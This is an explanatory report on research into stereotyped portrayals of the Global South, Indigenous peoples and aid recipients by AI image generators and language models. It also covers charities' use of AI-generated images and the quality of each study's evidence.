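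For 121 of the 135 nationalities, the default image was closer to the stereotypical image than to the non-stereotypical one, compared with about 68 expected by chance. This count treats tiny and large differences in similarity the same, and it includes many European nationalities. The Global South differed in that its stereotypical and non-stereotypical images also closely resembled each other. Rich and poor Bangladeshis looked much alike, whereas rich and poor Swiss people both looked quite different from the default Swiss person. Asking for a non-stereotypical image therefore helped less for people from the Global South, who needed it most.

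ViSAGe also scores how offensive the depictions are, and the scores are generally higher for Africa, South America and Southeast Asia. The scores are calculated from how often stereotypical attributes appeared in the images and earlier ratings of how offensive the words for those attributes are, not from ratings of the images themselves.

### How much real variety do the pictures cover?

Basu and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion v1.3's pictures with web photographs and found that the photographs were more varied.

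To measure the gap, they represented each picture as a point, with similar pictures close together. Around each generated picture they drew a boundary just wide enough to include a fixed number of its nearest generated neighbours. *Recall* is the share of real photographs that fall inside at least one of these boundaries. *Precision* is the share of generated pictures that fall inside at least one boundary drawn the same way around the real photographs.

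Suppose a generator draws 250 Indian cars that all look like the same battered white saloon. Each picture resembles some real photograph, so precision is high. But real photographs of new hatchbacks, taxis and jeeps don't resemble any of the generated pictures, so recall is close to zero.

The actual results followed this pattern on every continent, so even the pictures of American cars covered a narrow range. This is compatible with the low similarity scores that Ghosh and colleagues found for Americans, because those scores compare pictures of different activities, while recall is measured on pictures made from a single prompt. A generator can vary an American's clothes from one activity to another and still produce 250 nearly identical pictures of a golfer from one prompt.

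Image generators also produce a narrow range of pictures of people from outside the Global South. The more important differences are in what the pictures show and whether users can change that by adding details to the prompt.

### Indigenous peoples in rich countries

Australia and the United States had low similarity scores, but when Ghosh and colleagues added the word "Indigenous" to their prompts, people from both countries appeared in traditional headgear and ornaments whatever they were doing. Prompts for people wearing caps produced baseball caps for Americans but still produced feathers for Indigenous Americans. Only some Native American nations have feathered headdresses, and people who own one are unlikely to wear it for everyday activities such as cooking.

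The generated images also differed in setting. They showed Americans working at desks and Indigenous people working in the countryside with sticks and twigs. Australians were shown socialising in a flat, and Indigenous Australians on the ground outdoors. Images of parliament showed Americans sitting in a chamber and Indigenous Americans gathered around a fire.

This part of the study gives examples rather than scores or counts, so it doesn't show how many of the 25 pictures per prompt looked like this. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't identify details specific to particular indigenous peoples, so they can tell that the headgear persists but not which people it comes from.

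*Generative Imaginaries of Australia* (2025), by Tama Leaver and Suzanne Srdarov of Curtin University, covered more generators and found a similar contrast in housing. In May 2024, Leaver and Srdarov entered 55 short prompts into Adobe Firefly, Dream Studio, DALL-E 3, Meta AI and Midjourney, and collected about 700 images. They describe the results in *‘Australiana’ images made by AI are racist and full of tired cliches*. For "an Australian's house", Meta AI drew a brick house with a lawn and a swimming pool. For "an Aboriginal Australian's house", it drew a grass-roofed hut on red dirt, with a fire pit in front and Aboriginal-style designs on the walls. The other generators repeatedly showed the same kind of difference. Most Aboriginal Australians live in ordinary houses in cities and towns.

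Leaver and Srdarov also report that no picture of an Australian mother showed a First Nations woman unless the prompt asked for one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 700 images for 55 prompts is only about 13 per prompt. First Nations people are roughly 4 per cent of Australians, so a generator that matched the population exactly would still show no First Nations mother in 13 pictures more than half the time (0.96¹³ is about 0.59).

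In August 2025, a few days after the release of GPT-5, they asked ChatGPT to draw the two houses again. It drew a photorealistic brick house for the Australian and a cartoonish hut in the outback for the Aboriginal Australian, with a fire and a sky full of dot painting. One picture of each can't show how often the new system produces this stereotype, but the stereotype had not disappeared.

### Caste, religion and region in India

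National averages can also hide differences within a Global South country. India's similarity score was 0.70, but Ghosh and colleagues found that the pictures depended heavily on which Indians the prompt named.

The first comparison was between generated images of Brahmins, at the top of the Hindu caste hierarchy, and Dalits, whom that hierarchy excludes and whom higher castes long treated as untouchable. A Brahmin professor sat in what looked like a classroom, while a Dalit professor taught outdoors with students on the ground. The Brahmin stood inside a temple and the Dalit stood outside, an exclusion Dalits still face. When both studied at home, the Brahmin had better furniture.

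Specifying a religion in the prompt had a similar effect. A Muslim surgeon wore a prayer cap instead of a surgical cap in the operating theatre. A Muslim bowler in the national cricket team also wore a prayer cap on the pitch, although Muslims have often bowled for India without one. The prompt "going to school" produced a boy when it specified a Hindu, and a girl in a headscarf when it specified a Muslim.

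The Muslim surgeon had a religious marker in place of equipment that the job requires, while the Hindu surgeon had no religious marker. A visible marker alone isn't surprising, because a human illustrator asked for "a Muslim surgeon" might also look for a way to show the surgeon's religion.

Generated images of people from Northeast India repeatedly featured red clothing. A university speaker from Delhi addressed an auditorium of people dressed in many colours, while a speaker from Nagaland stood in what appeared to be an outdoor setting where everyone wore red. At a conference, a man from Assam wore a red-patterned sweater vest while other Indians wore suits.

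The evidence is again a few pairs of pictures with no counts, and the pairs mix images from two generators. Kalaido.ai, which is designed to work in 17 Indian languages, generated pictures of Indians in ordinary clothes at home, on a hike and on a flight, but the paper includes only six of its pictures, without scores.

### What newer generators still do

Most of these findings come from generators that have since been replaced. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, gave the same prompts to DALL-E 3 and Google's Nano Banana Pro, a 2025 model. The prompts covered people of 206 nationalities doing five activities (cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing football and working from home), and each model generated one image per combination.

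Traditional clothing appeared in 31.1 per cent of DALL-E 3's pictures and 25.7 per cent of those from the newer Nano Banana Pro. Alsudais also counted impractical clothing, such as robes or suits, in pictures of jogging and football, and found it in 13.6 per cent of DALL-E 3's and 18.2 per cent of Nano Banana Pro's. If we treat the images as independent, the fall in traditional clothing is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise in impractical clothing could be.

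The share of pictures that included traditional clothing varied greatly by region. Across both generators, it was 70.4 per cent for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0 per cent for South Asia. These figures overstate the stereotyping, because a white robe in an Omani coffee shop is unremarkable and a football picture counted if a single spectator wore traditional dress. Traditional clothing that doesn't suit the activity, such as a robe on a jogger, is better evidence of a stereotype, and the Middle East and North Africa usually ranked highest on that measure too.

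Automatic checks may not catch these errors. Alsudais had CLIP and two other models score how well each picture matched its prompt. When the prompt named the country, pictures with traditional clothing got higher scores on average. A developer who used such scores to choose the best pictures would tend to choose those with traditional clothing.

Some of the traditional clothing came from the hidden rewriting of prompts. DALL-E 3's rewritten prompts contained the word "traditional" for 50.3 per cent of the pictures with traditional clothing and 16.6 per cent of the others. That is only a correlation, but Urman and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of rewriting in an experiment. They took prompts about the United States, Britain, Australia and India, and gave both the original versions and those rewritten for GPT-Image-1.5 to two image models that don't rewrite prompts. Another model described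 the pictures, and the researchers compared the words in the descriptions.

For Australia, "outback" and "kangaroo" became distinctive only with the rewritten prompts, so the rewriting caused them. India was a partial exception, since bindis, dhotis (a wrapped garment for men) and curry appeared even with the original prompts, though the rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. India was the only Global South country tested, so the experiment gives little reason to think that better rewriting alone would fix pictures of the Global South.

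Prompt rewriting can also add a stereotype to the setting, which a study of clothing would miss. For "a person doing sports in Egypt", DALL-E 3's rewritten prompt described a runner in light sportswear with the pyramids in the background.

In the same audit, the rewriting flattened Switzerland and the Nordic countries most, adding snow and chalets to scenes about almost anything, so the pattern also doesn't simply divide rich countries from poor ones. *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era* (2025) proposes that the divide is now between English-speaking countries and everyone else, based on 396 images, one for each combination of 12 countries, 11 concepts and three models. Urman and colleagues' results only partly support this. The rewriting changed prompts about the United States and Britain least, but it repeatedly added a narrow set of local words to scenes about Australia.

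*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 still overwhelmingly produced white, light-skinned people when the prompt named no group.

Indigenous peoples and groups within countries have had less attention. Alsudais sorted people by nationality, and Urman and colleagues by language and place, so neither audit shows whether a newer generator would depict an Indigenous American in a baseball cap or a Dalit inside a temple. There is even less research on video generators. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) audits OpenAI's video generator, but only with English prompts and in Western settings.

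## Why do images of aid in Africa show white rescuers and poverty?

A picture of aid usually shows someone helping and someone being helped, so it shows which people an image generator puts in each role. In 2023 Arsenii Alenichev, a social scientist then at the University of Oxford, tried to reverse the usual roles. Working with the sociologist Patricia Kingori and the anthropologist Koen Peeters Grietens, he asked Midjourney 5.1 for images of Black African doctors treating white children, but it almost never produced them.

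### Black doctors and white patients

The counts below come from *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs treating white kids*, a 2023 report by the American broadcaster NPR, published by Michigan Public. One of the image prompts was "Black African doctors providing care for white suffering children", and another asked for a traditional healer from Africa treating poor, sick white children.

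| Request | Images | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black African doctors helping white children | Over 350 | Doctors white in 22, children almost always Black |
| Traditional African healers helping white children | 152 | White men in beads and bold prints in 25 |
| HIV patients receiving care | 150 | Patients Black in 148, white in 2 |

Midjourney could draw Black African doctors and suffering white children separately, but it failed when a prompt asked for both. The only picture of a Black person caring for a white child showed a healer holding the hands of a shirtless child wearing several beaded necklaces. Some pictures of doctors in Africa also included giraffes and elephants.

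Oxford's Ethox Centre describes the output as hundreds of pictures of white saviours and Black suffering. The counts support "Black suffering" much better than "white saviours", since only about 6 per cent of the pictures of doctors showed white ones. Usually the doctor was Black, as the team had requested, but the child was Black too, which they had not requested, though it is an ordinary sight in an African hospital.

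Alenichev told NPR that he wasn't designing a rigorous study. The figure of 22 is his estimate, and the team kept rewording its prompts to try to get the right picture, so the counts aren't failure rates for any one prompt. The team also reported no comparison with other unusual pairs of people. Image generators of that period often attached a description to the wrong object, so a request for a red cube and a blue ball could produce a blue cube. Such errors might explain some of the white men in beads. But random mix-ups should also have produced plenty of white children, who hardly ever appeared.

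The pictures of HIV patients exaggerate a real pattern. About two thirds of people with HIV live in sub-Saharan Africa, so if the prompt names no place, most of the patients should be Black, but not 99 per cent of them.

In *Artificial intelligence, real racism* (2026), Reda Sadki, who leads the Geneva Learning Foundation, recounts a later Midjourney test that Alenichev described when both spoke on a panel in February 2026. After many attempts, a complicated prompt produced a Black doctor with white children. As Alenichev generated further versions of the picture, the doctor turned white and the children turned Black. Sadki gives no counts, but the test is informative because it started from a correct picture, so the generator was able to draw the scene.

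In December 2025 *The Guardian* reported a similar pattern in Google's Nano Banana Pro. When asked for a picture of a volunteer helping children in Africa, it almost always drew a white woman surrounded by Black children, and some pictures included the logos of real charities. Google replied that some prompts can challenge its safeguards and that it keeps improving them. That reply doesn't fit these results well, because people who ask for a picture of a volunteer aren't trying to get round a safeguard.

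Alenichev's 2023 prompts specified everyone's race, so they tested whether Midjourney followed instructions. The Nano Banana Pro prompt tested which race the model gives a volunteer when none is specified. A user who asks Nano Banana Pro for a Black volunteer may well get one.

### Charity photographs, safaris and films

For the prompt "doctors help children in Africa", Midjourney once drew an elephant that seemed to be the doctor. Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024) used the picture in *The elephant in the room*, a commentary in *BMJ Global Health*, to explain where such scenes might come from. They argue that charities have spent decades publishing photographs of suffering African children and the foreigners who help them, while the tourist industry advertises wildlife and "unspoiled" villages. Some African organisations and herding communities go along with these portrayals because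 visitors pay to see what they expect.

Films also spread stereotypes of Africa. The commentary cites an analysis of 50 films made over a century, which found three recurring settings: a wild Africa without towns, an exotic colonial city full of street markets, and a modern city of poverty, corruption and violence. Companies repeat stereotypes too. In 2014, Delta Air Lines used a giraffe to represent Ghana, where no giraffes live.

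Alenichev and colleagues looked for these stereotypes with a search engine and in less than a minute found a site offering volunteers "rural villages" in Kenya and elephants in Ghana. Such material is easy to find, but how much of it Midjourney learned from is unknown because the company doesn't disclose its training data. Alenichev and colleagues say only that its models "presumably" learned from such pictures.

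There is better evidence that real aid photographs had the same faults before image generators existed. Charani, Shariq and colleagues (2023), in *The use of imagery in global health*, examined photographs in documents about infectious disease from organisations such as the World Bank. They found that the pictures showed women and children of colour in poorer countries with less dignity and respect than people in rich countries. Michigan Public reports that there were roughly 1,000 photographs, going back to 2015.

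The charity logos in Nano Banana Pro's pictures also suggest that it learned from charity photography. A model that puts a charity's logo into a scene with a white volunteer and Black children was probably trained on pictures of that charity's staff, although it could have learned the logo from a website and added it to the scene.

Captions may matter as much as the photographs. Visitors have more reason than locals to name the place in a caption, as with the "Moroccan kitchen", so an image generator may learn to associate "volunteer" and "Africa" with foreigners.

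The experience of the Nigerian filmmaker Malik Afegbua fits this explanation. He asked Midjourney for an "elegant African man on the runway" and got poor people in tattered clothes. He then supplied about 40 pictures of his own, including photographs of his parents and fashion shows, and Midjourney produced the well-dressed older models he wanted. So the generator could draw elegant Africans, but the word "African" made it more likely to draw poverty.

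### Did colonial archives contribute?

Alenichev looked for an older source in "human zoos", exhibitions at which Europeans and Americans displayed colonised people, many of them kidnapped, to paying crowds. Most took place between the 1870s and the 1930s. In July 2024, for *‘We can see a savage’* (2025), Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues uploaded 134 archive photographs that were already common online to a Midjourney function that writes captions for pictures. Midjourney's moderation filter rejected 34, and the researchers generated 20 captions for each of the other 100. They coded the 2,000 captions for five faults, and one caption could have several.

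| Fault | Examples | Share of captions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cultural erasure | Wrong people named, clothing called rags, coercion described as a celebration | 54.5% |
| Essentialism | Generic labels such as "tribal" or "traditional" | 41.6% |
| Othering | People called savage, exotic or primitive | 28.4% |
| Infantilisation | Adults called children, captives said to be having fun | 26.8% |
| Dehumanisation | People called animals or objects | 11.1% |

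A few captions presented captors as rescuers. One photograph shows six people from Congo whom the hunter James Harrison coerced into coming to London in 1905. The captions described Harrison, their kidnapper, as a "caretaker" and a "teacher". Another photograph, taken in Brussels in 1958, shows a white crowd feeding a Congolese girl across a fence, which one caption presented as a scene of inclusivity.

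The captions are often appalling, but they are weak evidence about where the stereotypes came from. The study has no comparison set, such as old photographs of white circus performers, so it can't separate colonial attitudes from bad captioning. The software misidentified a director of the Berlin Zoo as the Confederate general Robert E. Lee, but it might have made the same mistake with any bearded man in an old photograph. Alenichev did the coding himself, and the paper acknowledges that some of the categories are subjective.

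Seventeen of the photographs had legible writing on them. The software's captions for a picture of people from Cape Lopez, in what is now Gabon, shared words such as "savages" with the original description. The paper treats this as a striking parallel but notes that the software seemed to be responding to the text in the picture, so it may have copied the word.

Alenichev and colleagues say they can only speculate about how descriptions from these exhibitions might have reached a model a century later. Some of the captions included phrases like "in the style of" and a code that Midjourney users type to set a picture's proportions, which suggests that the captioning model had learned partly from users' prompts. If so, some of the "tribal warriors" may come more directly from people who typed those words in 2023, wherever they got the idea. Colonial archives are therefore a less well-supported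 explanation than charity photographs.

### "Poverty porn 2.0"

Aid organisations also use these pictures. Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues (2025) warned the field against "poverty porn 2.0" in *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era*, published in *The Lancet Global Health*. Down (2025) reported in *The Guardian*, in *AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images being used by aid agencies*, that Alenichev had collected more than 100 AI-generated images of extreme poverty from social media campaigns against hunger or sexual violence. They included children huddled in muddy water and an African girl in a wedding dress with a tear on her cheek. Individuals had posted some of the images, so the total isn't a count of charities' campaigns.

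Several large organisations have used generated images, and most gave a reason that had nothing to do with money.

| Organisation | What it published | Its explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amnesty International, 2023 | A Colombian protester seized by riot police | To avoid exposing real protesters |
| Plan International's Dutch branch, 2023 | A video on child marriage with a bruised girl and a pregnant teenager | To protect real girls' privacy and dignity |
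| World Health Organization, by 2023 | A Black child in dirty clothes in a ploughed field, with the words "When you smoke, I starve" | To avoid stigmatising real children |
| United Nations, 2024 | "Re-enactments" of wartime rape, with generated testimony from a Burundian woman | Removed the video and called it an improper use of AI |

Amnesty labelled its pictures as AI-generated but quickly withdrew them after criticism, according to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo. The WHO told NPR that it agreed with Alenichev about the risk of stereotypes.

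Generated pictures are also cheaper than photographs. *The Elephant in the Room* estimates that photographing a global health project can cost thousands of dollars and take several days to organise, while generating a picture takes minutes and needs nobody's consent. Noah Arnold of Fairpicture, a Swiss organisation that promotes ethical photography, told Down that cuts in American funding had increased the temptation to use generated images.

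Privacy seems to be smaller charities' main motive for using AI images, or at least the main one they state. *Charities Are Using AI Images. Most Haven't Told Anyone* (Bracegirdle, 2026) reports a survey of 116 people by the Saltways, a film company that works for charities. The most common reason for using AI images was to protect the people a charity helps, especially children and survivors of abuse. Emma Bracegirdle, who founded the company, argues that a generated substitute doesn't protect anyone, because it is a composite of old and possibly biased pictures. This goes too far, because a girl who has escaped a forced marriage is safer if her face isn't on a poster. But the poster may still misrepresent other girls from her country, who had no say in it.

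*Artificial Authenticity* (2026), a University of East Anglia study, collected 171 AI-generated images from 17 organisations. Poverty was the most common theme, with 51 images, followed by the environment with 35 and human rights with 32. According to Civil Society's *Rise in AI ‘poverty porn’ hurting charity sector, research warns* (2026), the study calls poverty "overwhelmingly dominant", though it was the theme of only 30 per cent of the images. Nearly 70 per cent of the images were meant to look like photographs.

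The organisations had labelled 85 per cent of these images as AI-generated, whereas more than half of the AI users in the Saltways survey did not label theirs. The samples differ, but the gap probably also exists because researchers can find labelled images much more easily than unlabelled ones that look like photographs. The 85 per cent figure is therefore probably too high for charities in general.

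### Stock libraries

Charities can buy finished AI images instead of writing their own prompts. Down reported that Adobe Stock was selling one for about £60 with the caption "Caucasian white volunteer provides medical consultation to young black children in African village". On Freepik, a search for "poverty" returned only AI images, according to PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos*. The quality varies. Benest (2025), in *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped*, describes an image of a mother sheltering her child "amidst the chaos of war in Africa" in front of an intact café.

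The platforms mostly hold other people responsible. Joaquín Abela, Freepik's chief executive, told Down that its users make the pictures and its customers decide which ones sell. He compared trying to change this to drying the ocean, but also said that Freepik had added more diverse pictures of lawyers and chief executives. Freepik could presumably change its results for "poverty" too, even if it can't control what people buy.

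Adobe declined to comment to Down. In March 2025, it had answered a similar complaint from Aboriginal critics about AI images on Adobe Stock that supposedly showed Indigenous Australians. According to Guenzler (2025), in *Adobe slammed for use of AI-Generated images of Indigenous people and artworks*, the body markings in these pictures were random, and one man wore a headband that looked Native American. Adobe said that content not marked as editorial reflects its contributors' "creative vision" and "should not be interpreted as factual", but a customer who searches for "Indigenous Australian" may not know this.

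### Can generated pictures train the next generator?

Alenichev worries that these images will spread across the web and end up in training corpora. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 photographs of volunteers in Africa, 600 of which show a white volunteer, and a generator trained on it draws a white volunteer 90 per cent of the time. If people post 500 of its pictures and the next corpus adds them to the original 1,000, 450 of the new pictures will show a white volunteer, and the overall share will rise from 60 to 70 per cent (1,050 of 1,500). The share rises because the generator exaggerates the original pattern, and it would have stayed the same if the generator had matched the original 60 per cent.

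A hundred campaign pictures would have little effect in a training corpus of billions. Stock libraries could more plausibly influence what models learn because they contain far more images, each with a detailed caption. The photographer Robert Kneschke estimated that people had uploaded 300 million AI images to Adobe Stock in three years, about the same as the number of real photographs added in 20 years, though Adobe disputes his figures. Developers could use the sites' AI labels to exclude AI images, but a label is easily lost when a customer downloads a picture and publishes it elsewhere.

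Down writes that training on generated images has been shown to amplify prejudice, a claim about such training in general. To measure the effect of synthetic aid pictures, researchers would need to train two otherwise identical generators, one with those pictures and one without, and compare their images of volunteers. Neither Alenichev's studies nor the East Anglia study included this comparison. The user codes in the human-zoo captions do suggest that material from AI platforms already gets into training data, at least at Midjourney.

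### Is the software or the aid sector to blame?

In another essay, Sadki argues that critics have misdiagnosed the problem, because racism and colonial habits in the aid sector created the demand for pictures of suffering long before Midjourney existed, and AI only made them cheaper to produce. He expects that if charities banned AI, large ones would return to staged photographs and consider the matter closed, while small local organisations would lose a cheap way to illustrate their work. His foundation uses generated images on social media, so he has a stake in the answer, but he also runs an annual call for health workers' own photographs.

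Alenichev partly agrees. At the February 2026 panel, he said that charities send photographers written briefs, often in "quite charged language", and would be very uncomfortable publishing them. He also accused large charities of hypocrisy for refusing to use AI on ethical grounds after their own pictures had "polluted the datasets" that smaller organisations now depend on.

Sadki's argument explains why a charity would choose a picture of a starving child, but not why Alenichev got Black patients when he had asked for white ones, or why Afegbua got rags when he had asked for elegance. A small Kenyan clinic that asks for a picture of its own doctors could also get a stereotype it didn't want, and changing the culture of a fundraising office in London wouldn't help the clinic, at least until the training data changed.

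It is also unclear how much charities gain from pity. Kate Kardol, a fundraising consultant for charities, said at the panel that she asks clients how they know pictures of crying children raise more money. She suspects many rely on habit.

### New rules for charities

By the time of Down's report in October 2025, Plan International had adopted guidance against using AI to depict individual children. Health Action International, a Netherlands-based group that campaigns on access to medicines, added a section on AI to its image policy soon afterwards, according to its *Poverty porn and AI*. The policy requires pictures to be accurate and to counter stereotypes. Fairpicture's *Poverty Porn in the era of generative AI* recommends hiring local photographers, or using maps and diagrams without people.

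Most of the activity in 2026 consisted of advice to charities. Bond's *Artificial authenticity* (2026), an article for British aid organisations about the East Anglia study, urged them to publish a policy on AI images, avoid photorealism and let the communities depicted help write the prompts and approve the results. Guidance on AI from Britain's Fundraising Regulator holds charities responsible for everything they publish, including material from outside suppliers, and recommends that they publish a policy, according to Mondaq's *Fundraising Regulator issues guidance for use of artificial intelligence in fundraising*. The regulator's guidance covers accuracy and oversight in general, so a charity could follow it and still publish a clearly labelled AI image of a white saviour.

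*Uncovering the Humanitarian and Nonprofit Sector's AI Governance Crisis* (Nhando, 2026) cites a survey of 2,539 aid workers in 144 countries, in which 93 per cent had used AI tools but only 22 per cent worked for an organisation with a formal AI policy. The survey covers every use of AI, so the share with rules on images is probably lower. In their replies, Google, Adobe and Freepik did not promise any specific change to pictures of aid.

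Donors may push charities further than the guidance does. Civil Society's *Public mostly opposed to charities using AI for personalised appeals, survey finds* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,097 people in the UK. Of these, 69 per cent opposed the use of AI to create fictional stories or images of the kinds of people a charity helps, and 12 per cent found it acceptable. Opposition fell to 44 per cent for AI-written stories based on real people's experiences and checked by a person.

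## What do language models write about these communities?

A story about a Ghanaian teacher can leave out what she is wearing, but a picture of her has to show it. Researchers who audit text therefore look more at plots, at which characters give help and which receive it, and at how models compare places.

### One plot for 236 countries

For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write 11,800 stories in January 2025, 50 for each of 236 countries and territories. The prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", or the same sentence with another nationality. Nearly all the stories shared one plot. The hero lives in a small town or village, or returns there from the city, and finds that people are losing touch with their traditions or that a developer threatens the place. The hero then brings everyone together, often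 with a festival.

In one Ghanaian story, the elders are weary and the young people care only about smartphones and the city, until the hero organises a festival and teaches everyone traditional dances. Some characters in the Indian stories leave their village to get an education, but many of them return.

The heroes in these stories are capable, their neighbours are kind, and nothing insults Ghanaians or Indians. Readers can see the flattening only when they read many of the stories together and find the same problem and the same solution in every country. Romance hardly appears, and serious conflict stays in the background. Stories for Malawi used the word "village" more than those for any other country, which is reasonable for such a rural country, but Malawian villagers also have concerns other than fading traditions.

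Even the stories about war ended the same way. In one Palestinian story, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp, the villagers paint murals and hold vigils, and a peace agreement eventually lets them go home. In the Israeli stories, war was mostly in the background, and in some of them the enemy was a developer who wanted to build hotels on an olive grove.

Stories for rich countries had the same plot. The typical American story was about a woman who gives up a stressful job in the city and revives her home town. Twenty-three of the 50 American titles began with "The Last Train", and 20 of the 50 Norwegian stories were titled "The Whispering Pines". Plenty of Norwegian writing has been digitised, so a shortage of text can't fully explain the sameness. Norway's best-known folk tales almost reverse the plot, since their hero, the Ash Lad, leaves home, wins a princess and half the kingdom,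 and never thinks of going back.

Rettberg and Wigers point out that the plot resembles the films of Hallmark, an American television channel. A *New York Times* analysis of 424 of these films found that in 40 per cent the main character returns to the small town where she grew up. If the model learned the plot from such films, Americans get a formula from their own popular culture, while Ghanaians and Norwegians get an American formula with local details such as dances or fjords added. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so the link to these films remains a guess.

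"Nearly all" is also a reader's judgement rather than a count. Rettberg and Wigers closely read the stories for the United States, Norway, Israel and the Palestinians, and sampled those from many other countries. They ask whether their prompt caused the sameness, since a request for "a potential Ghanaian story" may suggest that the story should be about being Ghanaian.

*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* found a similar result with a different prompt, for children's stories on set topics such as honesty and corruption. The researchers masked the words that identified each nationality, then counted the four-word sequences shared by pairs of stories on the same topic. For GPT-4o mini, two stories for different nationalities shared 2.1 per cent of their sequences on average, and two for the same nationality shared 2.5 per cent, so nationality made little difference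 to the remaining wording. But both figures are low, so the "templates" are recurring phrases, such as "there lived a young boy named", rather than whole stories with the names swapped. The method does not measure similarity of plot.

The same study checked the masked words against SeeGULL's list of known stereotypes. In GPT-4o mini's stories, Australia had the largest share of matching words, at just under 2 per cent. For 19 countries, most of them in the Global South, the matching words were offensive on average. These averages are weak evidence because some may rest on a single word. Three people rated each stereotype, so a score based on one word would be a whole number of thirds, as all ten of the highest country scores for GPT-4o mini are.

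### Wrong details from models that know better

Language models often get food and customs wrong in their stories, according to *TALES* (2025), in which 108 annotators from 71 regions of India checked stories by six models in English and 13 Indian languages. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026), a study of Indian oral traditions in language models, reports that these annotators found at least one misrepresentation in 88 per cent of the 540 stories. That percentage doesn't show how many mistakes each story contained, but the annotators made 2,925 annotations, an average of more than five per story.

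Models consistently made mistakes about social practices, social norms and food, and their stories about lesser-known regions had more mistakes. Stories in Indian languages also had more mistakes than English ones, even though the English stories contained more culturally specific detail.

The researchers then turned the annotations into separate questions about cultural knowledge, which the models answered with surprisingly high accuracy. A model might correctly say what a family in Nagaland eats at a wedding and still get the food wrong in a story. A high score on a cultural quiz is therefore poor evidence that a model will write accurately about the same place.

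### Doctors, patients and dreamcatchers

*Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024), an early audit, also examined which characters got which roles in stories written by models. It collected 500,000 very short stories between August and November 2023 from five models, all now obsolete: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The 100 prompts described everyday American scenes without mentioning race. Half put one character in a stronger position than another, as in "an American doctor who provides critical care for a patient in need".

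The researchers estimated characters' race from their first names, mainly using Florida voter records, to find out which groups the stories left out. Almost no name had more than a 10 per cent chance of belonging to a Native American or an Alaska Native. This method can't show much about Native Americans, because many have names like John and Sarah, and they are such a small share of Florida's voters that few first names could pass the threshold.

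Searching the half-million stories for explicit words was more informative. Only 13 characters were described as "Inuit", and 12 of them were sick patients. "Native American" characters held the stronger position in 19 stories, and in 18 of them they were teaching someone an old-fashioned hobby. In 68 of the 109 results for "Native American", Native Americans appeared only as a historical topic in a classroom.

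One GPT-4 story follows James, an American doctor who treats an Inuit elder by lantern light in a remote Alaskan village. The narrator praises James for ignoring "borders", although Alaska is part of the United States. The elder is unnamed, never speaks, and thanks James with a smile. This is a white-saviour story, and Shieh and colleagues also see the "noble savage" in it, an old stereotype of indigenous people as uncivilised but admirable. In another GPT-4 story, a Native American called Dale teaches a New Yorker to make dreamcatchers under an ancient oak while telling tales of his ancestors.

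None of the 13 characters was the doctor. Thirteen is too few for a reliable percentage, and the prompt required somebody to be the patient.

*Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the same stories for characters from other countries. In the prompts with unequal roles, 8,919 foreign characters held the weaker position and 145 the stronger one, a ratio of 61.5 to one. None of the 145 was African. Italians made up 42 per cent of them, and nearly all the Italians were teaching someone to cook Italian food.

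The ratio exaggerates the bias, because the prompts had already given the stronger role to "an American". Comparing the foreign characters with each other is more revealing. Of the characters from a group of eight countries that includes Guatemala, Haiti, Kenya and Nigeria, 57.5 per cent were patients of an American doctor. One is a Guatemalan girl with a failing heart who waits in a makeshift clinic for an American cardiologist. Characters from 14 mostly rich countries, including France, Germany and Brazil, appeared mainly as friends, partners or relatives, such as a French woman who learns poker from her American friend.

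Nguyen and colleagues then tested every country in the stronger role. They had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, write 292,500 stories about people from 195 countries, with prompts such as "a software developer from Canada who mentors a new employee". A foreigner appeared in the weaker role in 21 of the 1,500 stories about Americans (1.4 per cent) and in 151 of the 291,000 stories about everyone else (0.05 per cent). Most of the stories had no foreigners, but Americans helped foreigners far more often than other nationalities did, so the model was not just favouring whichever country the prompt named.

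The settings differed too. The researchers listed the phrases that differed most between stories about the 135 countries in the Group of 77, a bloc of mostly poorer states at the United Nations, and stories about other countries. The Group of 77 list included "bustling market", "mango tree" and "eyes sparkling", while the other included "final exam" and "coffee breaks". In one story, an Afghan insurance agent visits a Kabul market where insurance "was a foreign concept to many". The lists don't show how common any phrase was, and some differences are reasonable, since mango trees are rarer in Norway than in Ghana. The difference in exam phrases is harder to justify, because students in Ghana take exams too.

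Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a list of recognised countries leaves out indigenous nations and stateless peoples. Their new stories therefore can't show whether a more recent model would make an Inuit character the doctor.

In a larger audit, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) of the AI-testing company Giskard analysed over 650,000 stories that 23 leading models wrote in ten languages. They found that harmful stereotypes were usually specific to one language or shared within a cultural region, and that models stereotyped groups that people also stereotype locally. The other audits in this section, except *TALES*, used only English prompts and so would miss many of these stereotypes.

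### What a South African name changes

Most of these studies used small models through a developer's interface. McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *Insidious by Design*, instead tested chatbots that many South Africans use (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot), nearly always in their free versions, between September 2025 and February 2026. They asked each chatbot to complete two story openings for each of 12 names, one in which the character gets out of bed and one in which the character collects a matric certificate, South Africa's school-leaving qualification. They also asked each chatbot four questions about development. They interpreted the resulting 112 responses without counting features.

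Whatever the characters' race, women's stories were mostly about feelings and family, and men's were about plans. For example, Grok described two characters after their exam results. Schalk, a man with an Afrikaans name, has a full bursary to study mechanical engineering and a detailed schedule for the coming year. Jean, whom Grok made a woman, has three distinctions, but she wants to offer free financial workshops to families and promises to stay at her mother's table. Fathers were stoic and mothers wept in families of every race. Fiction from rich countries shows the same pattern, so it isn't specific to portrayals of Africans.

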